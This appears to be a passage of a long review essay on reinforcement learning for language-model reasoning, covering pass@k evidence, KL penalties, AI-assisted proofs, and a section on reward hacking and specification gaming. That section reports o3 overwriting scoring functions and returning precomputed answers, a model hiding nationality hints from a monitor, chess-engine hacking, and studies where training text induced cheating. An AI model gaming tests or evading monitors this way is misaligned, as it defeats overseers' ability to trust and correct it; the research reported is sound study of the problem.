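Wu and colleagues also prove that when only correct answers are rewarded, the best policy under a KL penalty never makes a correct answer less likely, so the chance of success within any number of attempts can't fall. That chance does fall in practice, so the objective itself doesn't cause the losses. The more likely causes are that training samples only a few attempts per question, and that updating the network for one question also changes its answers to others.

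### ProRL and its moving anchor

The main early case for the other side is ProRL, a recipe for prolonged RL that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. It uses GRPO with a KL penalty, along with changes intended to keep the model exploring. It also periodically replaces the anchor policy with a copy of the current model. Each reset returns the measured distance to zero, so the model can keep moving away from where it started, much as AlphaGo Zero's search always measured distance from the latest prior.

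Liu and colleagues hold that base models catch up mainly in areas their earlier training covered well, and that long RL can extend a model's abilities in other areas. Wu's team tested this on puzzles that the ProRL work had identified as hard for the starting model. They also corrected for right answers in the wrong format, which would otherwise have lowered the starting model's score.

| Puzzle | First attempt: before RL, after ProRL | Most attempts tested | Within that many: before RL, after ProRL |
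|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0%, 18% | 8,192 | 100%, 100% |
| Colouring a graph of 20 points | 0%, 88% | 4,096 | 90%, 100% |
| One-dimensional patterns | 1%, 4% | 2,048 | 57%, 68% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2%, 10% | 16,384 | 35%, 49% |
| Counting legs | 4%, 28% | 1,024 | 40%, 30% |

ProRL does very well on its first attempt at graph colouring, but the starting model would probably have caught up soon if the test had allowed more attempts. Its score rose from 76% to 90% between 2,048 attempts and the limit of 4,096. Boxnet is better evidence that reinforcement learning expanded the model's range. The last doubling of attempts raised the starting model's Boxnet score by only 1.3 points, and the one before by 2.4. At that pace it would need over a million attempts per puzzle to reach ProRL's 49%.

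The overall counts fit part of Liu's argument. Newly solved questions made up 3.6% of the second ProRL version's successes outside mathematics, compared with 0.7% in mathematics, where the starting model had presumably had the most training. But outside mathematics, this version also failed on 113 questions that the starting model could solve, while solving only 39 new ones. Long training with resets enabled the model to solve new questions on some tasks but reduced the total number it could solve.

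### Training on problems the model already solves

A fall in the total can hide real gains, according to Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If p is the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, a small increase in p raises the chance of solving it within k attempts by

k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is 198 when p is 0.001, and about 4 in 10 trillion when p is 1/8. RL typically samples eight attempts per problem. A problem with even one success among eight usually has nothing left to gain at 256 attempts, but training goes on narrowing the ways in which the model solves it.

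Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems for 20 rounds, without a KL penalty. Between rounds 5 and 20, average first-attempt accuracy on two harder sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but over time it became unable to solve a larger number of others.

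The base model might also have solved some of those problems with another 256 attempts, so the team's next experiment is more informative. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With 256 attempts per problem, this version beat the base model on the harder sets.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so Chen's team gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, which would have cancelled the penalty. This shifts probability from the sampled wrong answers to answers the model did not sample. A model can therefore learn from wrong answers alone, though the answers that gain probability were probably already fairly likely.

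A refined version of the method solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for ordinary GRPO. On three larger problem sets, the refined version ended 0 to 0.4 points above the base model, while GRPO and similar methods ended below the base model. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method for protecting rare solutions, and attributes most of that method's advantage to problems that remained solvable after training. The paper expects that new solutions will require additional help, such as a teacher, a search or a sequence of easier problems.

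*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* shows that a little teaching from a stronger model may be enough to expand the range of problems a model can solve. In each of three rounds, the researchers selected 20 problems at the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then continued with GRPO. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The method also chose its RL problems by difficulty, so the stronger model's solutions may not explain the whole gain.

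By 2026, several researchers had concluded that both sides had observed real effects. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) had already proposed that shrinkage and expansion occur in different stages of training. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that a model with a trillion parameters went through a short "discovery" phase, in which the range of solvable problems grew, and then a long "sharpening" phase within the new range. This result extends the evidence beyond most of the other comparisons, which use models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and it agrees with the smaller runs, where gains came early and losses built up later.

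Practitioners with small budgets tend towards the sceptical view. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a book about runs on one or a few graphics processors, has a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". After RL on real software bugs failed to teach a 14-billion-parameter model, Verma turned to distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. Runs this small give little evidence about what far longer training can do.

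### What pass@k leaves out

Most of this evidence depends on pass@k, which can mislead in several ways. For example, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Lucky guesses also help base models more, because their wrong answers are more varied. In one comparison on AIME problems, 16 attempts by a base model contained 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 for its RL-trained version.

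*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, RL-trained models outperformed base models at every number of attempts. The paper concludes that the base models' apparent lead came largely from correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

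But lucky guesses don't fully explain how base models caught up. They also caught up on programming, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. When Yue's team removed the AIME problems that a model could guess, the curves kept their shape. The team then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems that it had answered and whose solutions could be judged clearly. The RL-trained model had at least one for four of six.

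Format is another source of error. When Chen's team accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response, base models' scores rose on every set. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short RL mostly taught formatting, and that longer training added a smaller improvement in reasoning.

Repeated failure also proves less than it seems to. After n failures in n attempts, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is

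1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a base model fails a problem on all 256 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1.2%. After 8,192 failures, the bound is 0.037%. Problems labeled unsolvable before RL are therefore often ones the base model solves too rarely for the test to detect. If a problem with a 1% chance of success appeared in training, with eight attempts in each of 20 rounds, the model would have an 80% chance of solving it at least once, and RL could then build on that success.

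Pass@k counts the problems a model solves but doesn't show which strategies it used, as Abdulsalam and colleagues point out. A model that replaces a clumsy method with an elegant one doesn't score higher at large k, and a model that solves a new problem may have used an old method.

### Which decisions change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what RL had changed by combining Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained copy on 120 AIME problems. Both models ranked the possible next tokens at each step. The researchers used the RL-trained model's first choice where it differed from the base model's, and let the base model write everywhere else.

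| Method | Correct on first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with its own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL-trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The RL-trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens in the combined answers, and those tokens recovered 90% of its advantage on the first attempt. The word "Alright" alone accounted for about a third. An opening can have a much larger effect on easier problems. Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78% by fixing its first two tokens, slightly above the RL-trained version's 75%. Much of what RL does on familiar mathematics may therefore be to call up a kind of writing the model had already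 learned, though on harder problems this was the smaller part of RL's effect.

The later changes involve more than a habit of double-checking, and RL apparently taught the model when to reconsider or change course. RL-trained models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step, so Zhang and colleagues made the base model write it after formulas, at points where the two models tended to differ. Accuracy fell to 4.5%. In successful answers, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary content words.

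The team also tested whether literal sharpening, which makes likely answers more likely whether or not they are correct, could explain the gains. They sampled answers from the base model with each answer's probability raised to the fourth power. This improved scores by 2 to 4 points on an easier set but gave no consistent gain on AIME. RL does more than amplify a model's existing tendencies, because it rewards correct answers. The test is not conclusive, though, since this sampling method produced many long answers that never reached a result.

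At 256 attempts per problem, the combined system also solved more problems (67.5%) than the RL-trained model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%), although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The RL-trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own score with many attempts would imply. Reduced variety in its answers also lowers that score. Across 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, and the RL-trained model produced 3.2.

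Token comparisons show where a solution changed but not what kind of strategy it used. To find that out, researchers need tasks in which they can label the strategy, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did for forward and backward reasoning in modular arithmetic. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses equations between strings of symbols, which a model can solve either by derivation or by enumeration (trying out possibilities). Another language model labelled the strategy in each answer, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. RL taught the model to use derivation on the kind of equation it trained on, but on unfamiliar kinds it went back to enumeration, which worked badly there. When the researchers added a related family of tasks to the training, the model used derivation on the unfamiliar equations too. Whether a strategy learned through RL carries over to new problems can therefore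 depend on the mix of training tasks.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internals and concludes that RL changed the probabilities of the model's outputs without reshaping its representation of arithmetic errors. This supports the view that RL redirects existing abilities, at least for arithmetic.

For open-ended problems, nobody has a ready list of strategies to label. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) trained a model to divide its own answers into strategies without labels. One part of the system picks a code for each problem, and another writes an answer based on that code. Because the model could write good answers while ignoring the code, training puts most weight on tokens where the original model was unsure, which is often where methods diverge. On algorithmic tasks with known strategies,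 the codes matched those strategies. The study did not involve RL, but researchers could apply the method before and after RL to see whether the model gains a new strategy or only changes how often it uses the old ones.

### Removing or resetting the KL penalty

If the KL penalty kept models close to their starting point, removing it should let them move away. In the most direct test, Yue's team trained the same model with no penalty and with a penalty weight of 0.001. The two versions had similar first-attempt accuracy, but the one with the penalty solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts, even though one might expect a penalty for moving away from the base model to preserve that model's solutions.

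The direction of the KL divergence explains why the penalty offers so little protection. The penalty is averaged over the new policy's outputs, so it barely increases when the policy stops producing a rare solution. Suppose the base model produces a particular correct solution 1% of the time. A policy that drops this solution and keeps everything else in proportion has a KL divergence from the base model of ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. With a penalty weight of 0.001, dropping the solution lowers the reward by 0.00001. The direction of the divergence does not explain why the penalty made matters worse, but that result may be unreliable because each setting was run only once.

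Models also stay close to their starting point without a penalty. Wu's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally has no penalty. The trained model solved 150 Minerva problems within 256 attempts, and the base model had already solved 138 of them. When the team instead trained the base model to imitate worked solutions to the same training problems, the model gained 28 Minerva problems, compared with 12 under DAPO, and lost about half as many. This difference fits the idea that RL keeps models close to their starting point because they learn from their own attempts.

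A model can also improve a lot without moving far from its base model. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it is only 2.3 nats away, though RL may not find that policy.

When ProRL reset the anchor during training, its model became less certain about individual tokens (average entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats), but its final answers became more uniform (entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66). More varied wording is therefore poor evidence that a model is trying different solutions. Tang's team used another kind of reset. After training their base model by RL with a KL penalty, they returned to the original base model and trained it on the best solutions from that run. They removed the penalty in the next stage of RL because they expected it to restrict exploration unnecessarily.

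Both recipes changed several things at once, so their results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. A better experiment would vary only the penalty, run each setting several times, and measure accuracy, the variety of strategies and the KL divergence from the base model.

### Traces of human text and drift away from it

If habits from human text persist through RL, a model should make more mistakes when the right answer, or the type of task, is rare in text, even if the problem is no harder. The before-and-after studies described here did not vary how common an answer was while keeping the difficulty fixed. The closest evidence comes from Wang's team, which traced the effect of opening words such as "Alright" to the models' training data, though machines may have written much of that text.

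*Ring-Zero* provides less direct evidence. Its trillion-parameter model went through RL without any human-written examples of reasoning, yet it developed what Tang and colleagues call anthropomorphism, along with self-checking and structured formatting. They think the model developed all three because they are effective. That is plausible for self-checking, which helps anyone who makes mistakes. A human-like manner is less obviously useful in mathematics, so it more likely comes from the text the base model was trained on.

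The same project also found that standard RL made the model's reasoning hard to read, poorly structured and repetitive. A reward based only on the final answer does not encourage clear writing, and the usual way of adding up the training signal favoured long answers.

Small models also show signs of drift. Wu's team measured how well a starting model and its ProRL version predicted Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on AIME 2024 problems that neither could solve. Perplexity rose from 8.8 before RL to 14.9 after, which means the typical token became about 41% less likely. The model had moved away from Claude's way of writing, which is only a rough stand-in for human language.

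Developers can counteract the loss of readability. For the restart from the base model, Tang's team kept only the shortest correct solution to each problem and had the model remove passages it judged redundant. They report that the finished model's reasoning was clearly structured and concise, based on a comparison with other models in which a language model judged clarity. The second stage of RL had no KL penalty, but it began from these shorter solutions and no longer gave extra weight to long answers.

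## Case reports of AI systems exploiting flaws in their reward

A reward for correct final answers can have the unintended effect of making a model's reasoning hard to read. Some systems go further and earn a high score without doing the task. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that fulfils an objective as written but not as intended, which many researchers call reward hacking. Such behaviour may not be a departure from human strategies, even when no designer showed the system the exploit. People game their targets too, and a system that has read about this may have learned the exploit from them.

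### Two catalogues of surprises

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps the best-known list of cases. It had 30 examples in April 2018, mostly gathered from other people's lists, and anyone can submit more through an online form. Krakovna checks that each submission is gaming and not just a surprising solution. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes about programs that evolve by copying the best-scoring candidates with random changes. The team received 90 submissions after a call on mailing lists and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna credits Lehman's team for 14 of the 62 entries in her list, so the two catalogues overlap.

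Neither catalogue can show how often systems exploit their rewards, because nobody recorded the runs in which nothing odd happened. Contributors also submitted cases that had surprised them, so both collections probably underrepresent predictable exploits and make exploits look stranger than they usually are.

One can still sort the 62 entries by what people contributed to training. The counts below are based on each entry's short description and the title of its original source. The first row covers systems that learned from human demonstrations or human-written text, and the second covers systems whose behaviour people only judged or interrupted.

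| Human contribution | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations or text | 6 | An agent that tricked a sensor in a block-stacking task |
| Judgements or interventions only | 3 | A robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, by moving in front of the camera |
| Neither mentioned | 53 | Creatures bred for speed that grew tall and fell over |

This rule probably puts too few entries in the first row. Three of the 53 entries concern PlayFun, a program that learned what to aim for from a recording of a person playing, and two concern GenProg, which repairs programs that people wrote. Moving these five would raise the first row to 11. Even then, the counts do not show that human examples prevent exploits, because researchers may have trained far fewer systems on human examples in those years.

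### Exploits with and without demonstrations

Some exploits found from scratch depend on errors in a simulator. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. The simulator calculated motion in small steps, and its errors added up when a body part moved quickly. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts to swim at impossible speeds. A later simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Robots evolved that had only a few cells. They sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator moved them along by repeatedly pushing them back out.

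OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned by RL in a simulated playground with boxes and ramps. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, and could do so while standing on a box and holding it. Seekers learned to ride boxes to the hiders. They also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders learned to remove the ramps from the play area.

The creatures' twitching has no human counterpart, because people can't swim by exploiting errors in a simulator. Riding a box is closer to human behavior, since video-game players also look for bugs that let them move in ways the designers didn't plan.

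Agents trained with human demonstrations can still find such exploits. The demonstrators for an agent called R2D3 stacked two blocks so that one kept touching a sensor on the wall. R2D3 instead pressed an object against the sensor in a precise way that left it switched on without further contact. The demonstrations may have helped the agent reach the sensor, but it learned this trick through RL.

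In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of a language model's reward, and the model learned to write obscene text in natural language. This was a programming error, not an exploit, but it shows that unwanted output can still resemble what people write.

### Language-model agents that cheat on tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes exploits by OpenAI's model o3 on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but its program returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. In other tasks, o3 changed how the software compared answers, so that every answer counted as right, or replaced the scoring function with one that always awarded full marks.

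Programmers would recognise all of these as cheating, although METR notes that spotting an exploit can require careful reading of the code. The model often explained its plan openly. When METR asked whether one such plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all 10 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale. It also reports that exploits now involve more steps, and more complex ones, which may make them harder for people to follow.

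METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for better scores, but knows of only one person who used this kind of exploit. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

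So programmers know these tricks but rarely use them in METR's tests. A model of what people do in those tests would give the tricks a low probability, but a model of everything people write about programming might give them a higher one.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. Some offer shortcuts that office workers would recognise. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and can pass the automatic check by inventing a summary of the missing article. In a third, a customer-service agent can choose not to send angry customers the link for rating its work.

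The team compared four pairs of open models before and after RL on reasoning tasks. The rate of exploits rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Part of the rise may come from greater skill, because the models without RL sometimes failed to get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it. RL made familiar exploits more common, but the experiment couldn't test whether it also produces ones that nobody would think of, because the researchers had to think of each exploit to build the setting.

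Longer reasoning, the nearest equivalent to a longer tree search, had a weaker effect. All six models in this test exploited the settings more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Two Claude models also exploited the settings at high rates with no reasoning.

Agents that can run code have more ways to cheat than a Go program, which can only choose legal moves. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that code execution gives agents many new ways to find unintended solutions. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* describes a test in which researchers told language models to beat a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often hacked the test on their own. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

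METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Like the older catalogues, it does not count the runs without such incidents.

### Unintended but familiar

Whether designers intended a strategy is a separate matter from whether people would think of it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies another student's homework. This is familiar to teachers, although they don't intend it. In contrast, AlphaGo's move 37 served its designers' goal of winning, but people found it strange.

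A familiar exploit is also easy for RL to find. If a model trained on human data writes the expected answers directly into its program in 1% of its attempts at a hard problem, about 8% of groups of eight attempts would include this exploit, so training would soon reward it. A policy that always used it would be only 4.6 nats from the original model.

But a familiar exploit did not necessarily come from people. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by the tests they pass. Given a broken sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, one of its programs deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring software then gave full marks to programs that were still broken. GenProg was not trained on text about cheating. It found the same kind of exploit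 as o3 because the tests rewarded it, much as AlphaZero found familiar chess openings because they help win games.

### Training on text about reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic varied models' training text to test whether it made them more likely to cheat. They trained each model on one of two sets of documents that another model had written. The first set describes Claude as often exploiting its rewards, and the second describes it as never doing so. Both discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it. The first set contained 150 million tokens and the second 92 million, but the difference probably mattered little, because most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million.

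The researchers then set tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a product with known faults. The table gives results for the largest model in an internal series and for a base version of Claude Haiku.

| Share of responses | Before | After text in which Claude cheats | After text in which it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
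| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reading that Claude cheats made these two models reward hack nearly twice as often, although another model in the series showed no increase. Some of the "never cheats" documents said that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn reward, which may explain why that set also made models reason about reward more.

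Haiku rarely tried a more blatant exploit, overwriting the function that tested its code. After a short RL run that rewarded only the format of answers, it tried this in 0.09% of cases if it had read the documents about Claude cheating, and in 0.02% if it had read neither set of documents. The prompt included the testing code, with comments that described its weakness, so the documents didn't have to teach the model the technique. They seem to have made it more inclined to cheat.

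Training closer to Anthropic's usual methods eliminated or nearly eliminated these attempts and weakened the other effects. More of the effects remained after RL than after training on example answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because RL trains the model on its own samples, which the documents still influence. In another experiment, models rarely reasoned about reward after training on example answers. The team then gave them RL tasks that encouraged cheating, and the models previously trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Documents used in earlier training can thus influence later RL even when the model's current behaviour shows little sign of them.

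Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested a different message, that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They wrote about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) presenting this view and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on them. They then used GRPO to train the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. Nearly every run with the documents learned to cheat within 10 to 15 steps, faster and more reliably than runs without them. Runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost 100% of the time, with or without the documents. Here too, the prompts hinted at the exploits in both conditions.

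Jose and Stastny had hoped the documents would keep models that learn to cheat from also misbehaving in unrelated situations. But models trained on the documents scored higher on a measure of misbehaviour after RL (0.37 to 0.55) than the others did (0.25 to 0.36). The researchers think that ordinary training text had already linked cheating with bad character, and that their documents were too few to break the link. Creating a new link was easier. A model trained on documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. If the researchers' explanation is right, an association from human writing shaped what the models learned from RL.

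The starting model also matters. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models were very slow to learn to cheat on coding problems under RL unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. When trained on examples, GPT-OSS models extended cheating to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The two families differ in much more than their training text, so the cause is unclear.

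The document experiments come closest to showing that human data can supply an exploit, but machines wrote the documents, and in much larger amounts than a model would normally read on one narrow subject. A more direct test would retrain a model from scratch without human writing about cheating and compare how quickly it and the original model learn the same exploit.

### Training on what an overseer expects to work

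*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a training method meant to keep agents to plans that people understand. Ordinary RL favours actions that maximise the immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The overseer gives this score without seeing how the plan turns out. An agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

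In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model scored lower on the training reward but higher on good hidden tests.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. A monitor looking for mentions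 of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. Changing only the nationality on the application greatly lowered the ordinary RL model's score but did not affect the MONA model's.

The starting model's habits also affected these results. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still only hinted at it. They think this was because it already tended not to mention nationality before RL. In early versions of the programming task, the starting model tried to cheat so rarely that ordinary RL also produced safe behaviour.

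MONA works only if approval does not depend on results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden hints returned. MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as writing the expected answers into a program, so the overseer has to notice those.

A KL penalty depends on how likely the starting model was to take an action, whereas MONA depends on whether an overseer expects the action to help. The difference matters most for plans made of ordinary steps. Programmers often write simple tests, so a KL penalty hardly discourages a model from writing them, even when it does so to make its next step easy. Under MONA, the later reward for passing those tests doesn't reinforce writing them.

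Farquhar and colleagues object that KL distance doesn't measure how dangerous a behaviour is or how hard it is to supervise, and that designers have no good way to choose the penalty's strength. The teacher that learned to stay silent within its KL budget illustrates the first problem. Experiments by Gao and colleagues also cast doubt on the penalty, which helped no more than stopping training early.

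An agent trained with MONA can go beyond what people already do. If the approval score equals the result the overseer could achieve from the next situation onwards, the agent does at least as well as the overseer. But it learns only improvements whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37 this way, because the move's value surprised even experts. A KL penalty would permit such a move if the reward were high enough, but it would also permit an equally improbable exploit with the same reward.

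## New and familiar methods in AI-made mathematics

In 2026, language models trained on human text and then with reinforcement learning began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. The models had no human solutions to imitate, but their training text described the methods mathematicians had developed for such problems. A proof of an open problem always establishes a new result, but how it gets there can be more or less new. It may use a new combination, which joins known methods in a way nobody had tried or applies one in an unfamiliar field. Or it may introduce a new method that helps with other problems too. A planner that only combines known methods stays fairly close to human strategies, even if its results go far beyond what people had achieved.

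### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood series at the negative even numbers. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

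The proof turns this into a statement about sums over primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, plots the simplest one:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n) · (y/n − 1) − y · ln y + (1 + γ) · y

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The Riemann hypothesis keeps G(y) within about 0.046 · √y of a constant, which is 46 when y is a million. A zero with real part above 1/2 would cause larger swings. The guide divides the proof into three steps:

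1. For any small ε, certain weighted combinations of such sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^1.5, where Y can be as large as one likes.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push the sums over this limit, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs zeros on either side of 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

The last two steps use well-understood analysis. The first is the difficult one, and its idea comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns the number of points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov's method constructs a function that has a zero of multiplicity at least m at each of the N points. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so N is at most d/m, which is a strong bound when m is large. Multiplicity normally comes from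 making derivatives vanish, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof instead uses theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to x, it applies about √x of them in succession.

Alpöge set the overall direction of the work. He was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them new, and found the situation in number theory where they might work again. Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in areas Alpöge did not know well, and proposed the length of the chain. Alpöge is the only human witness to this division of labour. The division suggests that the strategy began with the kind of analogy mathematicians often use, and that the model also made strategic choices, at least one of which astonished an expert.

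The proof needed a great deal of known mathematics. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) runs to more than 500 pages and follows a shorter arrangement of the argument by Sernau. It relies only on published results, so the proof does not depend on unpublished theory. Its method could still be new, because a new method can be built entirely from existing results. Long chains of theta lifts may turn out to be such a method if they provide a substitute for multiplicity in other problems.

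Mathematicians have also begun to put the argument into more familiar terms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the complete computer-checked proof and drafted a guide in the style of classical number theory that lists the published results behind the proof. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, briefly derives the hypothesis from a single average over primes but leaves the main arithmetic bound to be proved elsewhere. If such accounts succeed, the proof may look much less strange than it did in November.

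In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and automatically sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into them. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two fields, both the highest figures of the five. Zador is not a mathematician, and his sorting relied partly on file names. The proof is also about 17 million lines long, so it may cover more fields because it spells out more background.

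According to Zador, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, but it may well contain such a connection. Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue, but that comparison leaves out Alpöge's analogy with Stepanov, which removed most possible lines of attack before the technical work began.

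Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. The comparison fits the surprise at the result better than it fits the proof's tools, since number theorists had used theta lifts for decades, while Go players avoided moves like AlphaGo's. The closest counterpart to Move 37 is probably the idea of using √x theta lifts in a row.

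### A human proof on the same day

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second proposed proof, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford. Vakil described it as "all human, with no AI". The mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining the manuscript for months, so it was not based on Alpöge's proof. Many number theorists withheld judgement because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed.

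If Masullo's proof is correct, people could prove the Riemann hypothesis from the mathematics of 2026 without AI. Similar central ideas in the two proofs would then suggest that the problem itself tends to lead to those ideas, while different ones would show that the model and Alpöge took a route that at least one successful human did not.

Quanta Magazine also quotes the number theorist Maksym Radziwill, who objected that Alpöge's four-page announcement contained "nonsensical statements" and that the computer-checked proof did not explain why the hypothesis is true. Claude's attempts at a readable version had come to over 250,000 pages. A proof can therefore use familiar concepts and still be organised in a way no person would choose. Rewarding a model for correct proofs does not favour short explanations, just as rewarding correct answers made some models' reasoning hard to read.

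Claude's earlier work on the problem was closer to existing research. In August 2026, it failed to prove the hypothesis when asked to, but found a new result about the zeta function's zeros along the way. Anthropic presented the result as taking mathematicians' ideas further.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

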